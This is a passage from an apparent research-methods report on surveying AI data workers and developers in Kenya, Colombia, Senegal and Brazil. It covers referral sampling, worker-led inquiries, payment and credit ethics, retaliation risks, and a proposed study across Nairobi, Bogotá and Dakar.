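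| Random households | Gives nearly every adult a known chance of selection | If one adult in 200 does data work, finding 385 means contacting about 77,000 |
| Employer's staff list | Covers all current staff | The company must agree, and staff may fear that it will see their answers |
| Paid tasks on a platform | Quick and cheap | Misses people who quit or lost their accounts |
| Union or association | People trust the sender | Favours activists and people with grievances |
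| Office gates and bus stops at random times | Needs no help from the company | Misses home workers, and managers can see who stops to talk |
| Referrals between workers | Reaches people on no list | Misses isolated workers |

Referrals are probably the best option for most of these groups, if researchers use respondent-driven sampling, a more controlled version of Seto's snowball sampling. A few varied participants each get a small number of invitations, often three, to pass on to other workers. Those who accept get the same number to pass on, and this repeats for several rounds. The limit stops one popular person from filling the survey with friends. Researchers also ask how many other data workers each person knows, and give less weight to people with many contacts because they are more likely to be invited. Someone who knows 40 others counts a quarter as much as someone who knows ten.

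This depends on workers being connected to one another. Kinyua told Kalia that labellers "both know and don't know each other", since some have worked together online for more than five years without meeting. Workers could pass invitations through their Telegram and WhatsApp groups, but most Brazilian platform workers don't belong to such groups. To reach them, researchers would also have to recruit people through paid tasks.

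Referrals don't show how many data workers there are. Koebler had the impression that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had done this work or knew someone who had. Researchers could replace such impressions with an estimate by using the "network scale-up" method, which asks random members of the public how many data workers they know. If adults in a city know 300 people on average, and 1.5 of those are data workers, then about 0.5% of adults do data work, which would be 15,000 people in a city of three million adults. The estimate will be too low if data workers don't tell their acquaintances what they do, which is likely when they have signed confidentiality agreements.

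### Workers who study their own workplaces

The Data Workers' Inquiry avoids some of these problems by paying data workers to do the research. Miceli and colleagues report that 25 workers in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Colombia, Venezuela and five countries in other regions took part between 2023 and 2025 and produced 21 works.

Each inquiry has four stages. The organisers first recruit workers, discuss the risks with them and sign contracts. The workers then choose their own research question, train in research methods and interview or survey their colleagues, with a budget for paying those who take part. Next, they analyse the answers and turn them into a report, film, comic or podcast, which a local lawyer checks before publication. Finally, the organisers publish the work under the worker's name or a pseudonym and help to use it in campaigns. The worker-researchers earn €35 an hour, the wage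 of an entry-level researcher in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours. Their total pay of €1,750 to €2,450 is more than the average Brazilian in Tubaro and colleagues' survey earned from platforms in a year.

Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama, chose to study migrant women who worked there. She was a migrant herself and interviewed former colleagues about sexual violence and their dependence on work visas. An outsider might never have got those interviews. She also learned that some dismissed migrants were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas, and the project helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women's passports and tickets home.

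Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who lives in Colombia, consulted other platform workers through Facebook and WhatsApp groups throughout her inquiry, and they helped her write the script of an animated film. This gave her a chance to check whether her account matched theirs. A researcher who interviewed each worker once would not have had that chance.

The method's main drawback is how it selects participants. The organisers required every participant to be already involved in organising, at least to some extent. Miceli and colleagues explain that such people have the knowledge and contacts to handle the risks. This is a good reason, but the rule excludes workers who like their jobs or have never thought of organising, which makes the participants less typical.

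The project also has a political aim, to help workers build power. One participant supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialist ideas, and the organisers were unsure whether the method should accommodate such views. They also admit that their editing could dilute what a worker wanted to say. Films and comics have little space to explain how the worker chose whom to interview, so readers can't easily judge how typical the stories are.

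These inquiries are therefore good evidence that something happens and how, but they can't show how often. They would be most useful at the start of a larger study, to find problems and test questions. Pidoux and colleagues did something similar with the union, whose members described their experiences, adjusted the pay brackets to local salaries, and timed the questionnaire.

### What data workers want from researchers

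Some data workers have begun to set terms for the people who study them. ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) announced an online panel for 23 October 2026, organised by the Data Labelers Association with the Edinburgh project. Kinyua was to chair it, and the speakers were the association's co-founder Dorcus Maundu, Milagros Miceli, and Rina Chandran, an editor at the news site Rest of World. The panel was to launch guidelines for researchers and journalists, written in response to "recurring harms" that data workers had suffered while taking part in investigations. The announcement stresses trust, care and solidarity but doesn't list the harms or give rules on payment, credit or repeated interviews, three topics that data workers and their collaborators have addressed elsewhere.

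**Repeated interviews.** Miceli and colleagues write that many participants in the Inquiry find interviews retraumatising and exploitative, so the project publishes its works under a licence that lets journalists and teachers reuse them without contacting the worker again. Kinyua, by contrast, told Kalia that most people rely on "basic research" and aren't willing to interact with the workers. Both complaints make sense if a few well-known activists get constant requests while nobody contacts their colleagues. University ethics committees are unlikely to notice this, because they usually review one project at a time and don't know that a participant has already told the same story many times.

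**Payment.** The 134 Kenyans in the December 2025 survey received no payment for their answers. At the $2 an hour that Kinyua says Kenyan data workers earn, paying all of them for 15 minutes would have cost $67. Researchers sometimes have good reasons not to pay, since money attracts people who only pretend to qualify, and a payment record can reveal who took part. But those risks seem manageable, and people whose main complaint is unpaid work have reason to expect payment.

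The Inquiry credits workers as authors, which led some academics to ask what the organisers had contributed. Credit also conflicts with safety. Three moderators in Germany had to use pseudonyms in their podcast about their employer, Telus Digital, so they can't easily show future employers that they made it. Researchers could offer such workers a private reference or certificate instead.

*Ethics of Data Work*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, finds that academic societies' ethics guidelines rarely address data workers. The paper is about academics who hire these workers to label data, but academics who interview them also need guidelines.

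### Confidentiality agreements and retaliation

Workers can lose their jobs for taking part in research. Kinyua told Kalia that workers sign agreements that explicitly forbid them to join a union. Kenya's constitution protects the right to join one, so a court might refuse to enforce such a clause, but few workers can afford to challenge it. Workers who have no copy of their agreement, like the moderators in the study by Tighanimine and colleagues, can't judge whether an interview would break it.

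Retaliation can also look like ordinary management. Kinyua says her quality score at Sama fell from 100% to 56% after she began to complain, as supervisors searched her work for mistakes. The company then put her on a performance improvement plan. A survey limited to dismissals would miss this, so researchers should also ask whether ratings, shifts or tasks changed after someone spoke up.

The Data Labelers Association keeps its members' names and number secret to protect them, and it avoided recruiting through online meetings because an employer's informant might attend. Researchers shouldn't ask for its membership list, but they could give the association invitations to pass on without ever learning who received them.

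Removing names doesn't always protect workers' identities. If a firm employed only three women to moderate posts in Tigrinya, a table reporting their answers separately would identify them to any manager. The moderators at Telus recorded their podcast in German because their accents in English might have identified them, and had their voices distorted. After taking legal advice, they named Telus and Meta despite their confidentiality agreements. Fuentes Anaya and her colleagues decided not to name any platform. Naming a company lets readers check and compare its practices, but it increases the risk to everyone who works there, including people who never agreed to take part. Kinyua claims that companies move work to other countries when Kenyans organise.

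A safer survey would ask about the worker's own pay, hours and health, and avoid details of the client's data or products. Researchers should store phone numbers separately from answers and delete the numbers once they are no longer needed. They should get legal advice in each country before they start, because a court could order them to hand over recordings if a worker later sued.

### A study in Nairobi, Bogotá and Dakar

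A study of three cities could test many of the open questions without covering all of Latin America and Africa. Nairobi would connect the study to existing research, Bogotá has a large outsourcing industry that few have studied, and Dakar would add a French-speaking city. Researchers would survey 400 data workers and 400 developers in each city, for a total of 2,400 people.

1. **Preparation (six months).** Six paid workers in each city, including some with no history of organising, would list employers, job titles and tasks and test the questions. At the Inquiry's rate and 60 hours each, their pay would come to €37,800. If they found fewer than about 1,000 data workers in Dakar, another city should replace it.
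2. **Survey (six months).** Recruitment would use limited referrals, with separate chains for developers and data workers. Participants would get $10 for answering, plus $3 for each person they recruited. The payments would total about $31,000.
3. **Interviews and documents (four months).** Researchers would interview about 25 people in each city, including managers and workers whose answers didn't fit the general pattern. They would also ask to see contracts.
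4. **Follow-up (a year after the survey).** The same people would report whether they still had the job, what they earned and how they used AI.

People who recruit each other tend to be alike, so 400 people recruited by referral provide less information than 400 chosen at random. If they provide about as much as 200 chosen at random, each estimate would have a margin of error of around 7 points, and only differences of 10 points or more between groups would be clear. That is enough to detect the large differences that matter most.

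If Teleperformance's staff in Bogotá had much longer contracts than its staff in Nairobi for similar work, the company's business model alone couldn't explain the short contracts in Nairobi. A study of 100 employees in each city would have to find a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share on short contracts to be convincing.

The question about disagreements would test whether scarce skills give developers power. Developers would have an advantage if, say, 40% of them had changed an instruction they objected to, compared with 10% of labellers. Similar shares would suggest that claims about developers' influence over AI are exaggerated, at least in these cities. Researchers could also copy questions about AI from Latinobarómetro and its African counterpart, Afrobarometer, to compare developers with other graduates in the same country without surveying those graduates.

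In the follow-up, researchers would ask managers why projects had ended, which would help distinguish work lost to automation from work that had moved to another contractor. If most managers could name another firm that had taken over the work, automation would account for little of the loss.
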